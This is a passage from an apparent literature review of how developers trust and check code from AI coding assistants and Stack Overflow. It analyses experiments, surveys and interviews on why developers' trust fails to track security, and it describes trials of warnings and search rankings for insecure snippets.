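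Most of the experiments were also too small to detect moderate effects. If an assistant reduced the share of programs with a flaw from 40% to 20%, an experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jost and colleagues had about 50 per group, Mousavi and colleagues had 22 per task and condition, and Perry and colleagues had 14 in their control group. A non-significant result from groups of this size is weak evidence about whether the assistant is safe.

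Researchers also differed in which programs they scored for security. Egli and Balebako recommend checking security only after a program passes its functional tests, and most of these experiments did something similar. This avoids counting code that does nothing as secure, but it makes the groups hard to compare if the tool affects who finishes, as in the Android experiment. Perry and colleagues counted all participants, which avoids this problem but mixes unfinished work with insecure work. Reporting both figures would be better, along with the total number of working but insecure programs.

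Telling developers that security mattered had inconsistent effects. It did not produce secure code in either of the recent experiments, although the same request led more freelancers to hash passwords in an earlier study. A password task has one well-known precaution, whereas a developer writing a secure OAuth program has to know about half a dozen. Four of the six experiments gave such a reminder, so they are weak tests of prediction 1, which concerns developers who aren't thinking about security. The experiment with planted flaws comes closest to testing this prediction, and its developers behaved as predicted, but it included no sound alternatives on the points that mattered.

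The evidence that assistants cause overconfidence is weaker than the evidence that developers are overconfident anyway. Perry and colleagues found a clear increase in overconfidence with an assistant. Two other experiments found smaller differences, and the assisted participants also scored slightly better. In the experiment with GPT-4o, participants were equally confident with and without the tool. Baseline overconfidence also varies, from about 10 points among the students who stored passwords to 70 among the Java developers, partly because the Java study used a much stricter definition of secure.

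### Trials with agents

All of these experiments tested completions or chat answers, and the newest model named in any of them is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. No published trial seems to have given an agent to some developers and not others yet, and then compared the security of their code.

The recent studies of agents use other designs. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) is a controlled experiment with two agentic tools and 400 web applications, but it has no human participants. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five agents with human ones in the same projects, but the work was not assigned at random, so the agents may have received easier or more routine changes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) draws on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them using AI assistants on security-related tasks,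 without a comparison group. Egli and Balebako also mention a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, but it was about productivity.

The older results may not carry over to agents. An agent can run tests, look up documentation and correct its own errors, so developers have less need to do some of what they did in these experiments, such as reading the code, running it or searching the web. An agent's code is also more likely to pass the functional check, which developers relied on in nearly all of these experiments. A useful trial would record which parts of each change the developer read, and include both tasks on which the agent is known to write secure code and tasks on which it isn't. Researchers could then calculate discrimination, which none of the six experiments allows.

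## What developers say about trusting AI code and what they do

Experiments cover a few hours of work with a tool the researcher chose. Surveys ask tens of thousands of developers about their ordinary jobs, and the companies that sell AI assistants can count what their customers accept. These sources seem to contradict each other, because many developers say they distrust AI code but use it every day.

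### What the Stack Overflow surveys measured

The most quoted figures come from Stack Overflow's annual survey. *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reports that 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, although 84% used AI tools or planned to. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports from the same survey that 33% trusted the accuracy and only 3% trusted it highly.

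Other articles put trust in 2025 at 29%, down from 40%, citing figures that come from Stack Overflow's own blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The post probably counted only people who chose "somewhat trust". In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% chose that answer and 2.7% chose "highly trust", or 43% in total. In 2025 the total was 33%, and subtracting the 3% who highly trusted AI leaves about 30%. Rounding could explain the difference from 29%. Trust therefore fell by 10 or 11 points on either count, and comparing 43% with 29% would exaggerate the fall.

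Even the 10-point fall may partly reflect a change in who was asked. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about trust, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they were using AI tools, so Stack Overflow probably asked only those users. If it asked everyone in 2025, some of the fall would come from adding people who avoid AI.

The overall trust figure also depends on which countries respondents come from. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Indian developers made up ten percentage points more of the sample and German developers ten points less, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points even if no individual's opinion changed.

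Stack Overflow used to ask how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". Its *Developer Survey 2026* instead asked how much they trusted the output "as part of your workflow" and offered answers with conditions attached. Of the survey's 30,903 responses, 14,304 included an answer to this question.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusts AI when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
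| Trusts it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trusts it only for low-risk work | 16.3% |
| Does not trust it for most work | 12.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that include some trust, gets 87%, and calls this "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could say in 2026, without changing her opinion, that she trusts it when she can easily check the output. For the same reason, the drop from 46% to 12% in the share reporting distrust doesn't show that developers distrust AI less. The 31% is also puzzling, since trust in 2025 was 33% or 29%, and 31% was the share who distrusted AI in 2024.

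Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey also changed its wording, asking about AI use "in your role at work" instead of in the "development process", and no longer asked respondents whether they were developers by profession. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers now ask few questions on the site, so the people who still see the invitation may not be typical developers.

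Neither version of the question mentioned security, so a developer who distrusts the accuracy of AI output may be thinking of code that won't compile. The most common complaint in the 2025 survey, from 45% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite".

The 2026 survey is more useful as a picture of one year. Few developers trust AI with important decisions, but few reject it for most work. About half say their trust depends on checking, so it is important to know what they check.

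### Distrust among people who use AI anyway

The larger surveys don't show whether the developers who distrust AI also use it, but a smaller one suggests that most do. In 2025, the Solidity project, which develops a programming language for blockchain software, surveyed 1,095 developers. 88% used AI tools at least monthly, and 45% distrusted the output. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% did both, because the two shares add up to 133%. These developers have good reason to be careful, since a flaw in a blockchain program can let an attacker take money directly.

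Developers also report limits on what they let AI do. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day, and 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. These limits concern the AI's tasks, so the code it writes on a developer's laptop still reaches the live system through the normal release process.

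About 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important that AI answers cite their sources. Stack Overflow, which sells its archive to AI companies, has an interest in that result. Citations would help developers who read the cited page. Prediction 2 suggests many will instead treat the link as a sign of quality, and citations would do little for them because the cited page may itself be insecure.

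### How developers describe their checking

Interviews give more detail about the checks. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, and read 190 Reddit posts and comments on the subject.

Nearly all the participants used an AI assistant, most of them daily, and about half used one in place of search engines and sites such as Stack Overflow. "Wherever I would formerly use StackOverflow, I now use OpenAI," one said. Most mistrusted the security of the suggestions, though few had encountered a security problem in AI-written code. Their mistrust came mainly from code that didn't work or was out of date, which led them to assume the tools would get security wrong too.

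Distrust that comes from code not working is likely to fade as the tools get better at writing working code, whether or not they get better at security. By 2026 the gap between working code and secure code was wide, and most of the working programs in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were still vulnerable.

Almost all the participants in Klemmer and colleagues' study said they read AI-generated code before using it. Many then pasted it in, ran it and fixed whatever failed, and about half had a colleague review the result before it was merged into the main project. When reading the code, most cared more about whether it worked than whether it was secure, and one said he didn't check security at all. Bai and colleagues heard much the same from developers who used forums, some of whom kept any code that ran.

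One participant did not worry because he generated only a few lines at a time, and he said such small functions "don't have security concerns at all". But even a few lines can be insecure, as with the empty TrustManager. Several others argued more cautiously that flaws are easier to spot in short code, which may be true for people who know what to look for.

Klemmer and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how much they check. The sample also probably leans towards careful people. Eight of the 27 were security experts, and their average score on a questionnaire about confidence in secure programming was more than twice that of an earlier sample of freelancers. In the Reddit discussions, however, where no researcher was asking about security, only two of the 68 relevant posts and none of the 122 comments specifically concerned it.

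Kudriavtseva et al. surveyed 105 developers and also found that the more experienced ones trusted the security of AI-generated code less. Novices tended to think they coded more securely with AI, while advanced developers tended to think they coded less securely. Both groups could be right, because an assistant that writes moderately secure code would raise a beginner's standard and lower an expert's. But the survey recorded only what developers thought of their own skill, and the controlled experiments give good reason to doubt such judgements.

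*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the most recent figures on checking before release, from a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written.

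CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the finding that 45% of respondents call review capacity their biggest bottleneck. The 47% may include cases where a person also reads the code. Still, an agent checking its own work is a weaker safeguard than a second person, and the agents that Sun and colleagues tested missed some of their own flaws even when asked to review the code.

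### Fourteen developers at work

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) used both interviews and observation, which can produce different pictures of the same people. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them write code with Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal.

In the interviews, most participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. One described the AI as a slightly junior colleague and said, "I trust him, but not 100%".

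The participants then chose a task. They could write the part of a web application that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a file-upload function that mixed up different users' files when several people uploaded at once. The instructions for these tasks didn't mention security. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt either, although they had just spent much of an hour discussing it. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, which is probably a slip, because 12 is the number who failed to catch an unstated security problem.)

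Two participants each caught a security flaw. The first was building the profile feature and saw that the AI's code took the user's ID from the request without checking it against the logged-in user, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending a different ID. She was the only one of the six participants working on this feature to raise the problem. The task description had asked for code that accepts a user ID in the request, so the AI was following its instructions, and noticing the flaw required questioning those instructions as well as the code.

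The second person fixed the upload function and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI pointed out that an attacker could overwhelm the server with traffic, which he said he hadn't thought of. His habit of asking let him find the problem without knowing about that attack beforehand. Mousavi and colleagues saw the limits of this habit when one of their developers also asked for a security review and then ignored the advice.

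The two who succeeded differed in seniority, and developers who began their careers before AI tools did no better than those who had always used them. Two successes among 14 people are very weak evidence about the effect of experience, but they suggest that the greater distrust experienced developers report in surveys does not necessarily help them catch more flaws.

The observation sessions have weaknesses. Participants were working on somebody else's toy project, and one who was satisfied with the result said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". Three people did only the project set-up, which offers fewer chances to notice a flaw than the profile feature does. No group worked without AI, so the 12 who noticed nothing might have written the same flaws by hand. But the interview should have made participants think about security more than usual, and they still left it out of their prompts.

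Some developers acted on their distrust in other ways. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he hadn't intended. Another preferred to review every proposed change separately, and was alarmed to learn during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. These precautions guard against an agent doing something unwanted, but they do little about insecure code that does what the developer asked for.

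### Counting acceptances and approvals

Usage records aren't distorted by memory or politeness, and they cover far more people. GitHub reported in 2023 that users of its Copilot completion tool accepted about 30% of suggestions. That looks like scepticism, and it is far below the 84% that Asare and colleagues recorded in their experiment.

However, a completion tool makes a new suggestion almost every time the developer pauses, so a developer can have a low acceptance rate and still rely heavily on the tool. In the C experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, some students ignored a memory flaw most of the times the tool suggested it but still ended up with it in their code. A developer who ignores a suggestion three times and accepts it the fourth has a 25% acceptance rate but the same program as someone who accepted it immediately.

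For coding agents, the closest equivalent is permission. Most agents ask before they run a command or change a file, and the user can switch off these requests. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on its agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using the product.

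Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Whether that is too many depends on what the agent asked for. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of them, but so, on average, would someone who approved 93% at random. Distinguishing these users requires knowing which requests were harmful, just as measuring discrimination requires knowing which suggestions were flawed. Neither GitHub's acceptance figure nor Anthropic's approval figures include that information. Approving a command is also weak evidence of whether anyone read the code the agent wrote.

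### When people misjudge their own work

Self-reports can also be wrong about things that people have just experienced, such as how fast they worked. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%.

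METR no longer found a slowdown in a later round with newer tools, published in February 2026. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because some developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

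The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 points, even though they could have timed themselves. Developers get much less feedback on security than on speed, because an insecure program usually looks and behaves like a secure one. It would be surprising if they judged security better, and the overconfidence in the controlled experiments suggests that they don't. An answer such as "I always check AI code for vulnerabilities" therefore needs support from observation, even when the developer is sincere.

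### Why distrust and acceptance go together

A developer can distrust an assistant and still have good reason to accept most of what it offers. Suppose a suggestion works with probability *p*, saves *b* minutes when it works, and costs *c* minutes when it doesn't. Accepting it saves time on average if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a working suggestion saves 20 minutes and a faulty one loses 30, accepting suggestions saves time on average when more than 60% of them work. A developer who believes that 70% work expects to save an average of five minutes by accepting each one. She could truthfully tell a survey that AI code is often wrong and still accept every suggestion.

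If one suggestion in 20 also has a vulnerability that eventually takes somebody ten hours to repair, that adds an average of 30 minutes of repair time per suggestion, six times what she gains. But the repair comes later and may fall to a colleague or a customer. She can't see that extra work on her screen, so her decision is sensible given what she can see.

The largest group in the 2026 survey said that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. The easiest thing to verify is whether the code works. Code with an empty TrustManager works, so a developer who pastes one in can feel that she has met her own condition for trusting it. Prediction 1, that developers accept code that works whether or not it is secure, can therefore hold even for sceptical developers, provided that seeing the code work settles their doubts. The interviews suggest that it does for many of them.

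Developers also rate their trust in a tool as a whole, but they accept code one piece at a time. Participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* gave AI a single trust rating and trusted it about as much for security-critical code as for routine code. A rating of 5 out of 10 doesn't help a developer decide which suggestions to doubt, a problem Lee and See called poor resolution.

Developers may also report some distrust because they think it is expected of them. Professional programmers know they should be sceptical of code they didn't write, and few will tell an interviewer that they paste it in unread. Nobody has yet published a study that compares developers' answers about trust with records of the sound and flawed suggestions the same people accepted. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap between what developers say and what they do comes from giving the expected answer, and how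 much comes from a reasonable judgement about risk that leaves out the harm an attack could do.

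## Why trust fails to match the security of the code

Most of the developers in these studies knew that AI code can be insecure, but many still accepted insecure code. Their trust could match the security of the code only if they looked for flaws, found out when they had missed one, and adjusted their trust in response. Six things may prevent this, and most of them existed before AI assistants.

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence isolates each one. Evidence counts for more when researchers varied the cause themselves, studied programmers instead of the general public, and measured security.

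| Possible cause | At work with copied answers? | What AI changes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security is not part of the task | Yes | The assistant can raise the subject | Experiments with programmers that measured security |
| 2. Vulnerabilities give no feedback | Yes | Suggestions arrive much faster | Experiments with students on general questions |
| 3. Fluent explanations | Yes, less often | Nearly every chat answer has one | Experiments on general questions and ordinary code |
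| 4. Little relevant knowledge | Yes | People can finish work in languages they barely know | Comparisons between people, with mixed results; for unfamiliar languages, interviews only |
| 5. No signs of origin or age | No | Votes, dates and authors disappear | Experiments that disagree; none on age |
| 6. Responsibility passes to someone else | Yes | The tool can seem responsible too | Interviews and surveys only |

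### Security is not part of the task

Developers judge a suggestion against what they set out to do, so code that connects to a server looks good to someone who only wanted a connection. When researchers tested this in the password studies, students and freelancers hashed the passwords far more often if they were asked for secure storage. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the freelancers' (p ≈ 0.01). A reminder also helped three of the four AI models that Wu and colleagues retested.

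On harder tasks, asking for secure code isn't enough. The developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues knew that security counted but still fell short, and most believed that they had succeeded, so the lack of a security goal can't explain the result. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) points out that a developer may have to name the exact protection she wants, such as hashing passwords with a salt, and that most developers lack the security experience to do so.

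An assistant can also bring up security when the developer doesn't. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found 102 conversations that mentioned security in a collection of developers' chats with ChatGPT. In 69 of them, ChatGPT had raised it without being asked. Most of these were general reminders, but 24 conversations included details specific to the user's code. In 14 of the 69, the user then asked more about security. One of these users, after a reminder about SQL injection, asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with prepared statements, which keep an attacker's text from running as a command. Stack Overflow commenters gave similar warnings, but often years after developers had copied the code.

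### Bugs show up at once and vulnerabilities don't

A suggestion with a bug often fails within minutes, and the developer becomes more careful. A vulnerability may go unnoticed until somebody attacks the program, which could happen years later or never. The developer therefore gets plenty of evidence about whether an assistant's code works and almost none about whether it is secure.

Suppose she starts with no opinion of a new assistant and accepts 20 suggestions. All 20 work, but 8 are insecure. A simple model of her learning is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to what she has seen:

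$$\text{Estimated success rate} = \frac{\text{successes seen} + 1}{\text{suggestions seen} + 2}$$

| What she does about security | Estimated share that works | Estimated share that is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that working code is secure | 95% | 95% |
| Spots one of the eight flaws, assumes the rest is secure | 95% | 91% |
| Learns about all eight flaws | 95% | 59% |
| Accepts that she has no evidence | 95% | 50% |

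More experience doesn't correct the mistake. If a developer keeps spotting one flaw in eight, she will come to estimate that 95% of suggestions are secure, when the true figure is 60%. After 2,000 suggestions she will be much more confident in that estimate.

Her error is to treat working as a sign of security. Bayes' rule shows when it would be one:

$$\frac{P(\text{secure}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{insecure}\mid\text{works})} = \frac{P(\text{secure})}{P(\text{insecure})}\times\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{secure})}{P(\text{works}\mid\text{insecure})}$$

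If secure and insecure code work equally often, the last fraction is 1, and seeing the code work should not change the developer's confidence that it is secure. With the empty TrustManager and a self-signed test server, the fraction can be close to zero. Unless she has told the app to accept that server's certificate, a successful connection should make her suspect that the certificate check is missing.

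The best evidence that feedback matters comes from outside programming. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 reasoning questions with two possible answers each. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The table shows how often it persuaded students on the fifth, among those who had first chosen the other answer.

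| Assistant's record | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, but a third experiment, which varied feedback and accuracy together, found the same pattern. Without feedback, students still said the always-wrong assistant made mistakes more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as readily.

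These were students answering puzzles, and the assistant was trying to persuade them, which a coding assistant normally doesn't do. Reliance was also high from the start and fell mainly when students saw errors. Developers may therefore trust an assistant too much without having 20 good experiences, as long as nothing lowers their initial trust. A study summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) found instead that good experiences raised developers' trust and bad ones did not significantly reduce it, but either pattern would leave trust too high.

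Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people also misjudge things they can see. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another study in which most participants preferred Copilot even though it didn't improve their speed or success. After four wrong answers in a row, the assistant in Jones and colleagues' first experiment still persuaded 61% of the students who disagreed with it.

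Copied answers gave no more warning of their flaws than completions do, but a developer might have pasted only a few a day. Someone using completions can accept dozens, and so can form a false impression of the code's security much sooner. Developers may also get less feedback on whether the code works. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* reports that, among more than 26,000 users of JetBrains code editors, those with AI assistance ran their code less often per hour.

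### Fluent explanations

Many Stack Overflow answers explain their code, but chat assistants almost always do, and in the developer's own terms. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that assistants often explain what the code does without explaining why it suits the project or what the tradeoffs are. For example, an assistant could truthfully tell a developer struggling with certificate errors that an empty TrustManager lets the app connect to servers with self-signed certificates. The developer would be pleased to read this, even if the assistant didn't mention that the app would also accept an attacker's certificate.

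In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants never learned whether Theta was right.

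| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Two of the values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they increase over-reliance. But agreement rose more for right answers (11 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points), and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Explanations made people rely on Theta more without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

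Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it explained the answer. Developers who don't ask follow-up questions lose a chance to find flaws in the suggested code.

People read the explanations at least some of the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, but included figures that make it about half. Agreement was 70% for those three and 83% for the consistent ones. Most insecure code comes with no such contradiction, because a description of what the code does can be accurate.

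Li, Treude and Turel (2025) ran a similar test on code in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* They asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone, then gave them a ChatGPT solution and let them revise their own. Half the solutions had comments explaining the code. Programmers who saw comments ended up with code more like ChatGPT's, not counting the comments themselves (p = 0.027). How much participants said they liked and trusted AI code generators did not predict how much of the code they used. All the ChatGPT solutions were correct, so the experiment shows that comments encourage adoption, but not whether they do so when the code is bad.

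Explanations can raise trust and reliance by different amounts. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to accept code changes with the help of an AI tool. They trusted the tool more when it explained more, but they followed its recommendations most often when it gave a moderate amount of explanation.

People don't always prefer the more polished answer. Participants in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. In interviews, those who had chosen ChatGPT's answers cited their politeness, thoroughness and textbook style, and had missed some of the misinformation. People can also trust code that comes with no explanation. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) studied next-edit suggestions, which propose the developer's next change anywhere in a file, and surveyed 269 people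 who write software. Their answers suggest that they often accept an edit because it looks plausible, without checking its security.

### Knowledge and experience

A developer who knows that a certificate check should sometimes fail can see the problem with an empty check. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, knowing the right answer only partly protected students from giving it up. In their first conversation, on a question they felt sure about, the assistant talked them out of a wrong answer 84% of the time and out of a right answer 57% of the time. In the experiment without feedback, each extra ten points of initial confidence cut the odds of being persuaded by about a quarter.

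The evidence from programmers is mixed. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with security experience copied less of the assistant's code, but the cybersecurity workers in the experiment with planted flaws did no better than anyone else. Li and colleagues found that expertise had no significant effect on how much AI code people adopted. Jost and colleagues found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. These studies compared people who may also differ in other ways, and none gave security training to some developers and not others, so they can't show whether training helps.

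One reason for the disagreement may be that general experience is a poor measure of whether a developer knows about a particular flaw. A student who read about unsafe YAML loaders last week could spot one that a developer with 15 years in Java would miss because they had never heard of the problem.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and lists developer expertise among the key influences on quality, but expertise is not one of the five groups of factors it counts. The largest group, with 14 studies, concerns prompts, and the others cover the task, the model, the programming language and how people interact with the tool. More of the studies measured whether code worked (18) than whether it was secure (13), and only two linked how people work with AI to security. The review therefore supports an effect of prompts and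 models much better than an effect of the developer.

The evidence on unfamiliar languages is all self-reported. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that AI lets them finish tasks in languages they haven't mastered, and that they trust the result only after reviewing it. They may mean it, but reviewing code for security is hard in a language one can barely read. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found developers more willing to use assistants when a task was either very familiar or completely new to them. They can easily check the code for a familiar task, but may hardly be able to check it for a new one.

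*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that occasional programmers have long adjusted code they don't fully understand until its output looks right.

### Missing signs of origin and age

AI suggestions lack the author, date and votes shown on an answer page, so this cause of the mismatch between trust and security is mostly new. Losing those details may not have harmed developers much, since votes and reputation were a poor guide to security.

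Experiments on code origin have usually told participants whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), which had 28 participants, developers often failed to recognise AI code unless told. Those who knew were better at finding and fixing problems, but it took them more mental effort. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code change. Labelling the change as human or AI made no detectable difference, but people accepted more wrong changes when the surrounding code was complex.

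Both results could be right. Participants in the smaller study had to repair the code, so they could act on a warning about its source, while a reviewer who only accepts or rejects code may hardly use the label.

In surveys, however, reviewers say that origin matters a great deal. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI, and 65% gave the AI ones a lower initial trust rating. Asking about both encourages people to report a difference. In the experiment with 385 participants, each person saw only one kind of label, and the difference did not appear.

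Links to sources restore some information about origin. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't click and about 20% of those who had no links. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Links also made people more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones, so some treated them as a sign of quality. The links in this experiment were mostly accurate, but a coding assistant that cited an insecure tutorial could make developers more confident in insecure code.

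None of these experiments varied the age of the code. The claim that a missing date leads developers to accept outdated code is plausible, but it is based on cases such as the student who copied from a 2013 tutorial even though the date was visible.

Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) also struggled to separate AI-written code from their own in the same project, and wanted tools that would mark it. Developers who can't tell which code the AI wrote can't go back and check it. The evidence for this difficulty comes only from interviews.

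### Responsibility that passes to someone else

Some of Bai and colleagues' interviewees left security to a reviewer or a specialist team, and AI gives developers something else to rely on. They may assume that a large company has tested its tool, or that an AI reviewer will catch what they miss. Rahman and colleagues describe research, based on 16 interviews and simulated reviews, which found that review by colleagues can turn individual responsibility into shared responsibility, and that replacing the reviewer with an AI disrupts this. These accounts describe how people feel and don't show that anyone reads code less carefully as a result.

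Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code than with human code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 44% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29% with AI changes and 15% with human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The paper treats the differences as upper bounds, partly because the AI question always came second.

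Records of code reviews give weaker support for the same conclusion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be taking more care with AI-written code, or the code may need more fixing.

Strict reviewers help only if they review the code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of public projects in which many of the pull requests from AI agents received no human review. A developer who is less careful because they expect a colleague to check the change may be relying on a review that never happens. Researchers could test directly whether expecting a review makes developers less careful by telling some that a colleague will review their code and others that nobody will, then comparing how many planted flaws each group accepts.

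## Trials of warnings and rankings for copied code

A developer who pastes insecure code usually gets no sign that anything is wrong. Researchers have tried to warn developers, or to make secure code easier to reach, on the page that holds the code, in the search results that lead to it, in the library it calls, and in the editor where it is pasted.

### Marking insecure answers on Stack Overflow

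Warning people away from an insecure answer helps most if a secure one exists. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, looked for secure alternatives to 6,442 insecure pieces of encryption code on Stack Overflow and found one with the same purpose for all but 40. In about three quarters of cases, the secure code was also very similar to the insecure code.

The researchers trained a neural network to recognise insecure encryption code and used it in a modified version of Stack Overflow. A warning box surrounded each insecure snippet, with a note beneath the faulty line and links to similar posts that the network rated secure. Snippets rated secure appeared in a green box. When someone copied an insecure snippet, the warning appeared again and the rest of the page blurred.

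They then gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour to complete five encryption and TLS tasks. They randomly assigned 16 to use the modified site and 11 to use the ordinary one. Nobody mentioned security to the participants beforehand. The odds of a secure solution were 3.7 times as high on the modified site (p < 0.01).

Most of the benefit came from two tasks. For creating an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure on the modified site, compared with 40% on the ordinary one. For writing a TrustManager that accepts only one server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The researchers report p < 0.001 for each task, but the percentages appear to represent 11 of 13 people versus 4 of 10 for the first task and 10 of 13 versus 3 of 9 for the second. Those counts would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04.

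The modified site had no significant effect on whether the code worked. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, about 0.24 to 2.6, does not rule out a sizeable drop in working code.

With or without warnings, people copied about one insecure snippet for every four secure ones. The control group then pasted the insecure code, while the warned group tended to drop it and look for something else. On three of the five tasks, nobody in the warned group pasted an insecure snippet. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the second warning, which appeared when people copied the code.

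However, on the task of choosing a TLS version, only 38% of the warned group's solutions were secure, and every insecure one came from a snippet with a warning around it.

### Putting secure pages first in the search results

Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, took an approach that didn't rely on warnings. They first had 192 developers search Google for help with encryption in Java. An insecure Stack Overflow page had a 23% chance of appearing among the top three results, compared with 9% for a secure one. Those three results received 79% of the clicks.

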